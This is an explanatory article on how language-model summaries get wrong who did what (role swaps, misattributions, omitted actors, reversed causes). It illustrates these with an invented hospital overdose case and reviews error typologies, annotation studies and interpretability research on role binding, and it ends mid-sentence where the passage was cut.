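# Errors in who did what when language models retell events

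## What counts as an error about who did what

People use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to summarise meetings, news stories, medical notes, accident files and computer logs. A summary can get every name and figure right and still be wrong about who did what. It may attribute one person's act to someone else, swap the person who acted with the person acted upon, leave out who acted, or present an effect as the cause. All of these are "role errors", meaning that the retelling gets wrong who did, said, suffered or caused something.

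A short invented incident makes the varieties easier to tell apart.

> Dr Hale stopped Mr Osei's codeine and prescribed 5 milligrams of morphine instead. The pharmacist, Brandt, misread the prescription and sent a 15-milligram syringe to the ward. The nurse, Lim, noticed the difference and warned Dr Hale, who told Lim to give the injection anyway. Lim injected the full syringe. The overdose slowed Mr Osei's breathing, and he spent two nights in intensive care.

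The table lists seven incorrect retellings of parts of the original. Five contain role errors. The other two, which give the wrong drug and the wrong dose, are included for contrast.

| Error | Retelling |
|---|---|
| Role swap | "Dr Hale warned Lim about the dose." |
| Misattribution | "Lim misread the prescription." |
| Actor omission | "The prescription was misread and the wrong syringe was sent to the ward." |
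| Two people merged into one | "Brandt, the nurse, misread the prescription and injected the morphine." |
| Causal reversal | "Lim injected the morphine because Mr Osei's breathing had slowed." |
| Entity error | "Dr Hale prescribed 5 milligrams of codeine." |
| Number error | "Brandt sent a 50-milligram syringe to the ward." |

Anyone with the prescription and the pharmacy's dispatch record would quickly catch the codeine and the 50 milligrams, because each replaces a correct detail with a wrong one. Checking names and figures would not catch the role errors, because every name and act in them belongs to the story. Yet they change what a reader would conclude about the case. "Dr Hale warned Lim" turns the person who raised the alarm into the person who received it. "Lim misread the prescription" moves the first mistake from the pharmacy to the ward. The causal reversal makes an overdose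 look like a treatment, even though morphine slows breathing.

The *actor* is the participant who performs an action, and the *affected party* is the participant who undergoes it. In "Lim injected Mr Osei", Lim is the actor and Mr Osei is the affected party. Linguists call them the agent and the patient, but those words have other meanings in writing about AI and hospitals. The affected party can also be the subject of the sentence, as in "Mr Osei was injected by Lim", where Lim is still the actor. The shorter sentence "Mr Osei was injected" is grammatical and true but leaves out the actor. Actor omission counts as an error about who did what only when the source names the actor.

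A role swap needs two participants in the same act, who change places. A misattribution only requires that the retelling assign an act that happened to the wrong person. The merged retelling also contains a misattribution, since Brandt injected nobody, but it leaves out Lim as well, so a reader would never learn that the pharmacist and the nurse were two people.

### How a language model writes a summary

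Summarising software used to be largely extractive. It copied the critical portions of a document, typically whole sentences, as B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Where did you get that?*, a report on summaries for intelligence analysts. Copying preserves the roles inside each sentence, but a reader who sees "She warned him" without the rest of its paragraph can't tell who warned whom.

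Language models usually write abstractive summaries, which put the content into new words. The model takes in the document and an instruction such as "summarise this", both cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). From all of that it computes a probability for every token that could come first in the summary. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again on the longer text, until an end marker comes up. For a document $D$ and a summary made of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the probability of the whole summary is the product of these steps:

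$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid D) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(w_t \mid D, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

No step in this loop lists the events and participants and checks the new sentence against that list. Training doesn't reliably make up for that. Most summarisation systems of 2020 learned by maximising the probability of a reference summary word by word. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this "does not necessarily reward models for being faithful". For example, "Lim warned Hale" and "Hale warned Lim" contain the same three words. Word-level training penalises a preference for the wrong order only at the names, and gives those positions no more weight than that of a poorly chosen adjective. Today's chatbots receive further training, including on human ratings, but they generally still write one token at a time.

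### Faithful is not the same as true

A retelling is faithful if it agrees with its source, whether or not the source is true. If the hospital's file names the wrong pharmacist, a faithful summary repeats the wrong name. A summary can also be unfaithful by adding something true that the source doesn't say. Maynez and colleagues looked at summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, whom the Conservatives had just picked as their candidate for mayor of London. One model added that the election was in 2016. The year was correct, but the article never mentioned it. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions when they improved a summary, but noted that researchers had reached no consensus on this.

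They also drew the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic errors that most later work has kept. An intrinsic error misuses material from the source. For example, one model called Sadiq Khan the "former London mayor", but the mayor in the article was Boris Johnson, and Khan was Goldsmith's Labour rival. An extrinsic error adds something the source doesn't contain, such as the first name "Nigel", which another model gave to Goldsmith. Other definitions focus more on whether the output contradicts the source than on where the material came from. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) illustrates an intrinsic error with a summary that dates a 2020 earthquake to 2015, and an extrinsic one with a flood that the document never mentions.

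Most role errors are intrinsic on either definition. The people and the acts both come from the source, and only the connection between them is wrong, so software that checks for unfamiliar names and numbers tends to miss these errors. Actor omission fits neither term, since it doesn't add to the source or contradict it.

### The FRANK typology

Earlier studies had mostly sorted summaries into factual and not factual. To find out what kinds of mistakes each system made, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) defined seven categories of error in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*. Their dataset, FRANK, contains 2,250 machine-written summaries of news articles. Three crowd workers judged whether each sentence was factual and, if it wasn't, chose the category of error. The systems that wrote the summaries are now outdated, but the typology is still used. Lee,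 Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, included its definitions in their prompts for language models to correct summaries, and Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, used it to build training data for a fact-checking model.

The typology is based on frame semantics, a linguistic theory in which a statement describes a scene, or frame. A frame has a predicate (usually the verb), core participants without which the scene makes no sense, and optional details. For example, prescribing requires a prescriber and a drug, but the day it happens is optional. Predicate, entity and circumstance errors correspond to these three parts. Coreference and discourse-link errors involve the connections between statements. Out-of-article and grammatical errors cover sentences that nobody can check against the source.

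| FRANK category | What is wrong | In the hospital story |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate error | The action or relation | "Dr Hale refused Mr Osei morphine." |
| Entity error | The core participants or their attributes | Role swap; misattribution; codeine for morphine |
| Circumstance error | Time, place, manner and similar details | 50 milligrams for 15 |
| Coreference error | A pronoun or other reference that points to the wrong thing or to nothing | Two people merged into one |
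| Discourse-link error | The order in time or the causal link between statements | Causal reversal |
| Out-of-article error | Content absent from the source | "Lim apologised to the family." |
| Grammatical error | Grammar so broken that the sentence means nothing | "The syringe Hale have warned." |
| (none) | | Actor omission |

FRANK explicitly counts a role swap as an entity error. Pagnoni and colleagues define that error to include "directionality errors where the elements are interchanged (similar to agent-patient swap)", although their example is a plain wrong name, in which the FDA, the American drug regulator, approves a COVID-19 vaccine in 2019 where the source has an Ebola vaccine. A causal reversal clearly counts as a discourse link error, since their definition of that error names both temporal order and causal links. Their example concerns order, with scientists running human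 trials of a vaccine before sequencing the virus.

Other rows are open to argument. Pagnoni and colleagues defined coreference errors with pronouns in mind, and Bai and colleagues added merged participants to the category. To create these errors, they take two related sentences and give the actions or attributes of both to a single subject. In one of their examples, a newspaper was first to report some criminal charges and a district attorney didn't return requests for comment. In the merged version, the newspaper reported the charges and didn't return the requests. An annotator could reasonably call that an entity error, because the wrong participant is attached to the second act, and language models often do. Given one worked example, DeepSeek-V3.2 applied the label "entity" to 38 of the 64 coreference errors that Bai and colleagues had planted.

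Wrong numbers also lack their own category. Pagnoni and colleagues count a wrong year as a circumstance error, and Bai and colleagues do the same for a sentence that swaps the numbers of students and teachers killed in a shooting. A strict reader might still count the wrong dose of 50 milligrams as an entity error, on the grounds that it is an attribute of the syringe.

Actor omission has nowhere to go. The crowd worker's first question was whether the sentence is factual, and "the prescription was misread" is factual.

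### What the labels hide

A table of FRANK categories therefore doesn't show how often summaries get roles wrong. Entity errors were the largest class in FRANK's own counts, but that total combines writing "codeine" for "morphine", naming Lim in place of Brandt, and swapping Hale and Lim. The discourse-link total likewise combines reversed causes with events told in the wrong order.

The label matters because people design remedies around it. Lee and colleagues describe entity errors as cases where the semantic roles of entities differ from the source, which is close to a definition of the role error. They say earlier correction methods concentrated on entity errors because these are common and fixing them takes little more than replacing the wrong entity with the right one. That works for the codeine error but not for a role swap, which needs two replacements at once. Correcting only the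 first name in "Dr Hale warned Lim" produces "Lim warned Lim".

Most newer schemes also fail to separate misattribution from other errors. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) has a language model work out the error categories for itself. In a sample report by GPT-4o, the heading "Entity Misidentification" covers both a wrongly identified entity and an action attributed to the wrong one. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) sorts summary sentences by how well the source supports them, not by the kind of error. One of its source articles previews a fight in which José Aldo defends his title for the eighth time, against Conor McGregor. A summary made it McGregor's eighth defence, a clear misattribution that is labelled "Contradicting", as a wrong date would be. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a scheme for summaries of conversations, is a partial exception because it gives speaker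 misattribution its own label.

Human annotators also disagree about how to categorise errors. In FRANK, where all three crowd workers agreed that a sentence was wrong, their agreement on the category had a kappa of 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some workers put discourse-link errors under "predicate" or "entity". When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third chose "not an error" about 70 per cent of the time. Pagnoni and colleagues think this happens because someone who has just read the article supplies the missing person without noticing that the summary never names one. Readers of a summary can't do this if they haven't read the article, and usually they haven't.

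### Hard cases

In the cases so far, the source makes clear who did what. Sources often leave this unclear, or make it clear but still allow more than one honest retelling. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) sorts such cases into 16 types. In each type, a summary sentence can count as faithful on one interpretation and unfaithful on another.

Blame is harder to assign when several people contributed to an event. Mr Osei ended up in intensive care after Brandt misread the prescription, Dr Hale overrode a warning, and Lim pushed the plunger. "Lim was to blame for the overdose" doesn't misstate what anyone did, but it adds a verdict that the source doesn't contain. Two of the types that Koupaee and colleagues list apply here: inferences that rest on a value judgement, and causal relations that the source doesn't state. It helps to check who did what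 before considering blame. A retelling that attributes one person's act to another contains a role error. If it only assigns blame, it contains an unsupported addition, which may be just as damaging but calls for a different correction.

That test doesn't cover every case. "Brandt's mistake put Mr Osei in intensive care" attributes to Brandt only what Brandt did, yet most readers would conclude that Brandt alone was at fault. "The hospital gave Mr Osei three times the prescribed dose" is true, but it mentions the institution instead of the three people involved. Either sentence might do as a headline, but in an accident investigation both leave out what the reader wants to know. None of the labelling schemes above has a good category for them.

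Acts done on another's orders are awkward for a different reason. Ordinary English often credits them to the person who gave the order, as in "the general bombed a town". So "Dr Hale gave Mr Osei 15 milligrams of morphine" is arguable, since Dr Hale ordered it, but "Dr Hale injected Mr Osei" is wrong, because injecting is something a person does with their own hands. "Lim decided that Mr Osei should have the full dose" makes the reverse mistake, crediting Lim with a decision that Dr Hale made in the source. A summary can also make an act more hands-on than its source does. In an example from Koupaee and colleagues, the document has a boy's parents rescuing him from a pit, and the summary has them jumping in and pulling him out, when they may have used a rope instead. A retelling can avoid the ambiguity with a few more words by keeping both the order and the act ("on Dr Hale's instruction,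 Lim injected...").

Some sources report what somebody else claims. Suppose an accident file reads "Lim said that Brandt misread the prescription", and the summary reads "Brandt misread the prescription". Ding and colleagues would count the summary as supported, because their rules treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable and require only anonymous claims to keep a mark of uncertainty. They took this convention from the way people read academic papers. It works there because a citation usually points to evidence, but it suits an accident file badly, since Lim has an interest in the answer and the summary turns one colleague's accusation into a finding. Under the definition of a role error, the summary is missing the person who made the claim.

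Finally, the source or the summary may have two readings. Ding and colleagues discuss an article about the Russian jet shot down near the Syrian border in 2015, in which Turkey insists that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". In a summary, this became Syrian airspace. The annotators of an earlier benchmark had all marked that as an error, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it ambiguous because "its" could refer to either country. In one summary sentence that Koupaee and colleagues examined, Angela Merkel speaks "after US President Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both, which the source doesn't support, or that Merkel spoke after Trump's comments and after Brexit, which the source does support.

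How many sentences count as ambiguous depends on how broadly researchers define ambiguity. Professional linguists working for Koupaee and colleagues found 131 ambiguous sentences among 770 from meeting summaries (17%), while Ding and colleagues marked fewer than 1% as ambiguous, mostly because they put sentences that need outside knowledge in a separate category.

A source can be ambiguous about who did what. In "Lim told Brandt that she had misread the prescription", "she" could refer to either of them if both are women. A faithful summary keeps the ambiguity or includes a note that the source is unclear. A summary that names Brandt may well be right, but it adds a claim that the source doesn't establish. Checking that claim takes evidence from outside the two texts, such as the pharmacy's records or a conversation with Lim.

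## How common these errors are beside errors in names and numbers

Few researchers have counted role errors as a group, so any estimate has to draw on studies that sorted errors in other ways. Three such studies cover language models' summaries of basketball games, short stories and novels. A fourth covers newspaper corrections, which give some idea of the mistakes people make. In the basketball summaries, wrong player or team names were a little over half as common as wrong numbers. In the short story summaries, the most common faithfulness errors were mistakes about what a character did. In the summaries of novels, 95% of errors were additions to the source, according to an automatic count, leaving 5% for names, numbers and roles together.

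Some of these figures are rates, meaning the number of errors in a given amount of text, such as 100 words. Others are shares, meaning the proportion of all errors that belong to one type. An error type's share can rise even when its rate stays the same or falls. For example, if a model stops inventing dates and nothing else changes, role errors become a larger share of its mistakes, although it makes just as many as before.

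### Basketball reports

The play-by-play log of an NBA game has more than 450 entries, which record the time, team, player, action and score. Writing a report from the log is a good test of whether a model gets who did what right, because a reader can check almost every statement against the log. In *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) had two freely available models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, write reports on 30 games. Both models came out in 2024, before the season began, so they couldn't have learned the results in training. Each model wrote three reports per game, each from a different version of the log, for a total of 180 reports averaging 400 to 500 words. One of the researchers checked every report by hand and marked 3,312 errors.

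| Type of error | Llama-3.1-70B, per 100 words | Qwen2.5-72B, per 100 words | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1.82 | 0.93 | 33% |
| Name | 0.66 | 0.80 | 18% |
| Objective wording | 1.35 | 1.25 | 32% |
| Subjective wording | 0.31 | 0.61 | 12% |
| Context | 0.10 | 0.19 | 4% |
| Not checkable | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1% |
| All | 4.29 | 3.82 | 100% |

The shares are for both models combined and are calculated from the rates and the number of words each model wrote. They correspond to about six number errors and three or four name errors in an average report.

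"Name" covers any wrong player or team, including acts credited to the wrong player. For example, both models credited LeBron James and Anthony Davis with a series of baskets that Knecht and Davis had scored. Sundararajan and colleagues noticed a few cases like this, in which a model named a star instead of a lesser-known teammate.

A count of wrong names is a better guide to misattribution in basketball reports than in most kinds of text. These reports rarely mention a player except to say what he did, so a wrong name usually gives one person's act to another. But the original log shortens names to an initial and a surname, and a model that expands one incorrectly has got a name wrong without confusing two players' acts. Some misattributions are instead counted as "context" errors, which include acts credited to people who weren't in the game. For example, Qwen put Frank Ntilikina and Christian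 Wood into a game between the Cavaliers and the Rockets, though neither man was on either team. Adding the context errors raises the share from 18% to 22%, so about a fifth of the errors in these reports involved the wrong participant.

"Objective wording" mostly covers errors where the player is right and the act is wrong. The models described jump shots as layups and a turnover as a rebound, and wrote that a team had tied a game when it hadn't. These errors were nearly twice as common as wrong names. A few may be role swaps, since "outscored" is one of the verbs the models misused. For example, "the Hawks outscored the Lakers" swaps the two teams if the Lakers scored more.

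Llama made about twice as many number errors per 100 words as Qwen, but it also wrote about twice as many numbers (8 to 12 for each quarter of a game, compared with Qwen's 5 or 6). If those figures hold for whole reports, both models got roughly a fifth of their numbers wrong. Some of the errors came from arithmetic rather than copying. One Llama report has James and Davis "combining for 63 points". The log doesn't give their combined total, so the model had to add it up, and the correct answer was 77. The prompt prohibited calculating individual players' points, but Llama often did so anyway. The count of wrong numbers in basketball reports therefore depends partly on how much the models calculated, which makes it a poor guide to how often a model would miscopy a dose or a date.

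The name count is also less certain than the number count. A second annotator independently checked nine of the reports. Of the errors that either annotator marked, both marked 96% of the number errors but only 71% of the name errors and 57% of the objective wording errors. The 71% is a rough figure because the nine reports contained only 21 name errors.

### The effect of the input format

The three versions of the log describe the same plays in different formats. In the original text, a blocked shot is a single phrase in the column for Atlanta: "D. Hunter misses 2-pt layup from 10 ft (block by L. James)". The model has to infer from the wording which of the two opponents did what. The table version has separate cells for the primary player (De'Andre Hunter), the secondary player (LeBron James), the event, the outcome, the distance and the score. The third version puts similar fields into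 JSON, a data-exchange format that labels each value and nests related values.

| Version of the log | Length in tokens | Llama-3.1-70B, errors per 100 words | Qwen2.5-72B, errors per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 13,000 | 7.05 | 6.04 |
| Table | 28,000 | 3.20 | 2.92 |
| JSON | 70,000 to 80,000 | 2.17 | 2.14 |

Giving the models JSON instead of the original text cut errors by 69% for Llama and 65% for Qwen, even though it made the input five or six times as long. Format had a far larger effect than the choice of model. Partial eta squared, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.81 for format and 0.06 for model.

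These figures cover errors of every type. Name errors also varied significantly with the format, although Qwen still made more of them than Llama when both worked from JSON. Sundararajan and colleagues think the labelled fields help because they keep each action attached to its details. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate this effect from those of other differences between the structured versions and the original. For instance, the structured versions spell out the players' full names, which removes one cause of wrong names whatever the layout.

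When a log already has a field for the actor, it is still better to give the model those fields than to turn them into prose first. The summary will need checking either way, because at the JSON rates a report of 400 to 500 words contains around ten errors. Many sources, such as witness statements, have no such fields, and to fill them in somebody has to decide who did what before the model starts.

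### Short stories

Fiction has fewer numbers to get wrong and leaves more for the reader to infer. In *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine experienced writers, who supplied 25 stories they had never put online. Three models from 2023 summarised the stories, and the writers judged the summaries of their own work. Seven of the writers also highlighted errors and sorted them by type, finding 104 faithfulness errors in 69 summaries.

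| Type of error | GPT-4 | Claude 2.1 | Llama-2-70B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 5 | 6 | 28 | 39 (38%) |
| Feeling | 5 | 8 | 10 | 23 (22%) |
| Character | 2 | 1 | 15 | 18 (17%) |
| Causation | 2 | 9 | 4 | 15 (14%) |
| Setting | 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 (9%) |
| All | 16 | 26 | 62 | 104 |

The 38% in the top row covers all "action" errors, meaning any mistake about what a character did, and not only role errors. If the hospital story from the previous section had been one of the 25, "Dr Hale warned Lim" would be an action error, and so would "Lim ignored the difference", which has the right person doing the wrong thing. Subbiah and colleagues print an example of the second kind, in which a summary says that the narrator decided to stay at the summit, when the line "The cold settled into me" is meant to show that the narrator died there. Role errors can also appear under other labels. One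 Claude summary was wrong about whom the narrator was attracted to, and the writer labelled that error "feeling".

The totals also depend heavily on Llama, which made 28 of the 39 action errors and 15 of the 18 character errors. Llama couldn't process the longer stories whole, so the researchers split them into as many as four parts, had it summarise each part, and then had it summarise the summaries. In the process, it sometimes merged two characters or split one in two. Without Llama, errors about feelings come first, with 13 of the remaining 42, followed by 11 about actions, 11 about causes, 4 about settings and 3 about characters. Action errors therefore rank first in the full totals mostly because of one outdated model.

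The people who wrote the stories should be excellent judges of what happens in them, but other people might have sorted the errors differently. Three researchers who independently sorted 60 of the errors reached a kappa of 0.51, slightly better than the agreement on error categories in FRANK.

### Novels

The count for novels is much larger but less trustworthy, because a model classified the errors. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models from 2024 the full text of 16 recent novels, averaging about 100,000 tokens each. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3.1-405B and a smaller model from each of their families. Each model answered 814 questions with short summaries, producing 4,884 in all. GPT-4o then judged whether each sentence was faithful and assigned an error type to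 each unfaithful one.

It classed 95% of the errors as extrinsic and 5% as intrinsic. Within the intrinsic errors, 54% were relation errors (wrong verbs, prepositions or adjectives), 45% were entity errors (wrong names, numbers or pronouns) and 1% were sentences with several mistakes at once. As shares of all errors, those come to:

$$0.05 \times 0.54 = 2.7\%, \qquad 0.05 \times 0.45 \approx 2.3\%, \qquad 0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.05\%$$

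On these figures, role errors that recombine material from the source make up at most 5% of all errors. The true share must be lower, because that 5% also includes simple errors in names and numbers. GPT-4o labeled about 43% of all sentences unfaithful, so intrinsic errors of every kind affected roughly one sentence in 45.

There is good reason to doubt the 95%, however. Each question concerned one passage of about 4,000 tokens, and GPT-4o checked the answers against that passage alone, although the models writing them had the whole book. If a summary correctly mentioned something from another chapter, GPT-4o couldn't tell whether it was invented. If a summary attributed an act from another chapter to the wrong character, the mistake would look like an addition instead of a role error. On questions about the plot, GPT-4o accepted 55% of all sentences but only 27% of those that matched none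 of the key facts in the passage. That gap is consistent with GPT-4o rejecting correct details from other chapters, but real inventions would produce the same pattern.

Deng and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgments with those of three human experts. GPT-4o agreed with the experts about 92% of the time on whether a sentence was faithful, but the comparison didn't cover the type of error.

### Mistakes in human reporting

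Newspaper corrections are one of the few sources on what people get wrong when they report events. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) covers 234 corrections that the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. Iwamoto sorted the corrections into 11 categories, which the three then refined together.

Numbers, including dates and units, account for 79 of the corrections (34%). Another 57 (24%) concern named entities, such as "Washington State" instead of "Oregon State". In 23 more (10%), the journalist wrote the right sound with the wrong Japanese characters, most often in a person's name. The rest are 41 other wrong words, 30 errors that take more than replacing a word to fix, and 4 grammatical errors.

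No category covers acts credited to the wrong person. A simple misattribution would count as a named-entity error, because replacing one name corrects it. Correcting a role swap means replacing two names, so it would probably count among the 30 phrase-level errors. One of those 30 comes close to a role error because it gets both the act and the affected party wrong. In the article, somebody imposed sanctions on Deloitte, when in fact they had criticised KPMG.

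Corrections are also a biased sample, because they include only mistakes that the editors missed, somebody later noticed, and the newspaper agreed to correct. A wrong date is easy to prove, but if a manager complains that an article credited him with a colleague's decision, the newspaper may disagree, or the wording may be vague enough to defend. So corrections probably understate role errors. Without knowing how many articles the newspaper published, we also can't use them to tell whether journalists make fewer mistakes than models do.

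Some human mistakes are rare in models. Iwamoto and colleagues checked 620 wrong answers in two collections of model errors for miswritten characters, misplaced digits and wrong units, and found only one case. The same three categories account for 49 of the 234 newspaper corrections, about a fifth. The model errors came from answers to questions, not from summaries, but it makes sense that an editor used to catching typing slips will have had less practice with model errors.

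### Why the shares differ

| Study | Texts | Who sorted the errors | Number errors | Name errors | Other labels that can include role errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sundararajan and colleagues | 180 basketball reports by two models of 2024 | A researcher | 33% | 18%, including acts credited to the wrong player | Objective wording 32%, context 4% |
| Subbiah and colleagues | 69 summaries of short stories by three models of 2023 | The stories' authors | No label | No label | Action 38%, feeling 22%, character 17%, causation 14% |
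| Deng and colleagues | 4,884 summaries about novels by six models of 2024 | GPT-4o | Part of entity errors | Part of entity errors, 2.3% | Relation 2.7%, extrinsic 95% |
| Iwamoto and colleagues | 234 corrections of articles by journalists, 2020 to 2023 | A researcher | 34% | 24%, plus 10% for miswritten characters | Phrase-level 13% |

Wrong numbers make up a third of the errors in both the basketball reports and the newspaper, but that looks like a coincidence. The models often got their sums wrong, while the journalists also mistyped digits and confused units.

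Part of the difference between the rows comes from what the sources contain. A game log is full of scores and times, so a report on it has many chances to get a number wrong. A short story has few numbers, but its reader constantly has to infer what people did and why. An accident file is in between. Its summary can simply copy most of the doses, times and distances, but has to keep the acts of several people apart. Role errors could well make up a larger share of the errors in accident summaries than in basketball reports, but none of these four studies tests that.

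Much of the remaining difference between the studies comes from how they label errors. For example, a model retelling the hospital story might write "Lim misread the prescription", which has the wrong person, or "Brandt ignored the prescription", which has the wrong act. The basketball scheme would put the first under "name" and the second under "objective wording". The short-story scheme would put both under "action", so its 38% can't be compared with the 18% for names in basketball. In the study of novels, naming the wrong person would be an entity error, and so would giving the wrong dose.

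The schemes also treat inventions differently. If a summary said Lim apologised to the family, which never happens in the story, the short-story scheme would count this as an action error because it concerns something a character did. The scheme for novels first separates out material that isn't in the source, so it would count the apology as extrinsic without classifying it further. This difference alone could make action errors a large share of errors under the first scheme and relation errors a tiny share under the second, even if the summaries were equally bad.

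Newer benchmarks still have this problem. *LongNovel* (2026), a test of how well models detect errors in summaries of novels, has eight categories, but it puts swapped subjects and objects under "Entity Hallucination", together with wrong pronouns and wrong descriptions of places. Its figures also wouldn't show how often each type of error normally occurs, because the researchers planted many of the errors themselves to keep the eight types roughly in balance.

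The basketball study is therefore the best of the four as a guide to role errors. A person counted the errors, most disputes can be settled by checking the log, and the scheme mostly separates naming the wrong player from naming the wrong act. Its result, about one error in five, applies to two models from 2024 and one sport.

### Newer models

Models have improved since then, but their summaries still rate below human-written ones. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries by humans and by five recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, without telling them which were which. On scales of 1 to 5, the human-written summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness. These ratings don't separate errors in names, numbers and roles. As of December 2026, no hand-annotated breakdown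 of that kind is known for models released that year.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest comparison. It describes a system that asks an assistant questions about a meeting transcript, learns which kinds of question lead to bad answers, and then asks more of those. Across 20 transcripts and three assistants, the system found 1,049 answers that models judged to be bad. A model also sorted these into eight categories, in which speaker misattribution came third with 16.0%, just behind "unjustified quantification" with 16.9%.

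The strongest of the three assistants, GPT-5.2-chat, answered 5.2% of the questions badly, against 10.1% for GPT-4.1 and 15.3% for GPT-4.1-mini. Misattribution also made up a smaller share of its failures, 10.7%, which works out to about one misattribution for every 180 questions. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because the system was looking for questions that cause trouble. In a test on five of the transcripts, its questions drew bad answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 2.9% for a version that chose the kinds of question at random.

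## How a model works out who did what in a single sentence

A model can only summarize who did what correctly if it got the roles right in the sentences it read. The main clues to the actor in an English sentence are word order, the voice of the verb, and plausibility. In an active sentence such as "the tiger punched the panther", the actor comes first. In the passive "the tiger was punched by the panther", the tiger still comes first but is now the one being punched, and only the words "was" and "by" show the change.

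Readers can often work out who did what from plausibility, without using the grammar. Given the words "ball", "kicked" and "boy" in any order, most people would guess that the boy did the kicking. Psychologists test whether a reader uses the grammar at all by writing reversible sentences, in which either participant could just as easily be the actor. The key sentence in the hospital story is reversible. "Lim warned Dr Hale" and "Dr Hale warned Lim" both describe ordinary events, so a model can't use plausibility to work out which of them happened.

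A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers and recomputes the list in every one of its layers. Components called attention heads bring in information from other tokens. For each token $i$, a head gives every token $j$ that it can draw on a weight $a_{ij}$, and then adds up what those tokens contribute ($v_j$) in proportion:

$$z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

If a head links "punched" mainly to "tiger" in the active sentence and mainly to "panther" in the passive one, it tracks the actor, not just the first noun. This kind of internal link between a participant and an act is called a *binding*. Most chatbots can use only earlier tokens, so in the passive sentence they can't connect the panther with the punch until they reach the last word.

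### Looking for roles inside the model

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, searched for bindings in four models: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon. They started with 94 active sentences and wrote four altered versions of each.

| Version | Example | Roles compared with the base |
|---|---|---|
| Base | The lawyer saved the author | |
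| Near-synonyms | The attorney rescued the writer | Same |
| Passive | The author was saved by the lawyer | Same |
| Role swap | The author saved the lawyer | Reversed |
| Near-synonyms, passive, role swap | The attorney was rescued by the writer | Reversed |

For each sentence they recorded the model's list of numbers at a single token, one that can reflect the whole sentence. In three of the models this was the full stop, and in BERT it was a special marker. They then compared each altered version with its base by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

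$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The critical comparison is between the passive and the role swap, which both use the same nouns and verb as the base and put the author first. If the numbers mainly reflected who saved whom, the passive would be closer to the base, but the role swap was closer in all four models. This was true of nearly every set of sentences in BERT and a large majority in Llama 2.

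People judged the sentences the other way round. Denning and colleagues asked 120 participants to rate how similar pairs of sentences were, from 1 to 100, without telling them to look at roles. They rated the passive as much closer to the base than the role swap was, and the role swap as about as far from the base as the version that changed everything.

A representation can contain information about roles even when other information dominates it, so a second experiment looked for roles in smaller parts of the models. Denning and colleagues wrote 1,200 sentences about giving, in 12 grammatical structures that ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". They varied the structures to rule out shortcuts. With only simple actives and passives, a program could learn that two sentences mean the same if their nouns are in opposite orders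 and only one of them contains "by".

A simple classifier was trained to decide whether two sentences had the same giver and recipient. It learned from ten of the twelve structures and was tested on sentences in the other two, with a separate run for each of the 66 possible pairs of test structures. Guessing would score 50%.

The classifier mostly scored below 60% when given the models' lists of numbers. The best layer, in GPT-2, reached about 63%, but its score ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures were left out. This variation looks more like the result of partial shortcuts than of a general grasp of roles.

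Attention heads did much better. The best of BERT's 144 heads reached 79%, and its score barely changed as the grammar of the two sentences diverged. In most structures, this head weighted the verb-to-giver link more heavily than the verb-to-recipient link. As a rough human benchmark, Denning and colleagues used the share of participants, 70%, who rated a pair with matching roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. The head's higher score doesn't show that BERT is better than people at this, because the classifier trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the participants gave only a few ratings.

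### How far these results reach

BERT and GPT-2 Small each have a little over 100 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), while Llama 2 has 7 billion and Persimmon has 8 billion. Denning and colleagues chose models trained only to predict words, and left out chatbots because they receive further training. They tested attention heads only in BERT, because their method requires a model that can use the words both before and after a given word.

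Finding a role in an attention head also doesn't prove that the model uses it. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey (2026) intervened on heads that link verbs to their subjects and compared the effect on the model's predictions with that of the same intervention on randomly chosen heads. The effect was only marginally larger by one measure, but significantly larger by another that covered the whole distribution of possible next words.

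Newer models give a somewhat better picture. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, tested three language models, Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, on sentences like "the linguist will see the chef". Their hypothesis is that a model stores such a sentence as a sum of bindings, each of which combines a word $f$ with a grammatical position $r$:

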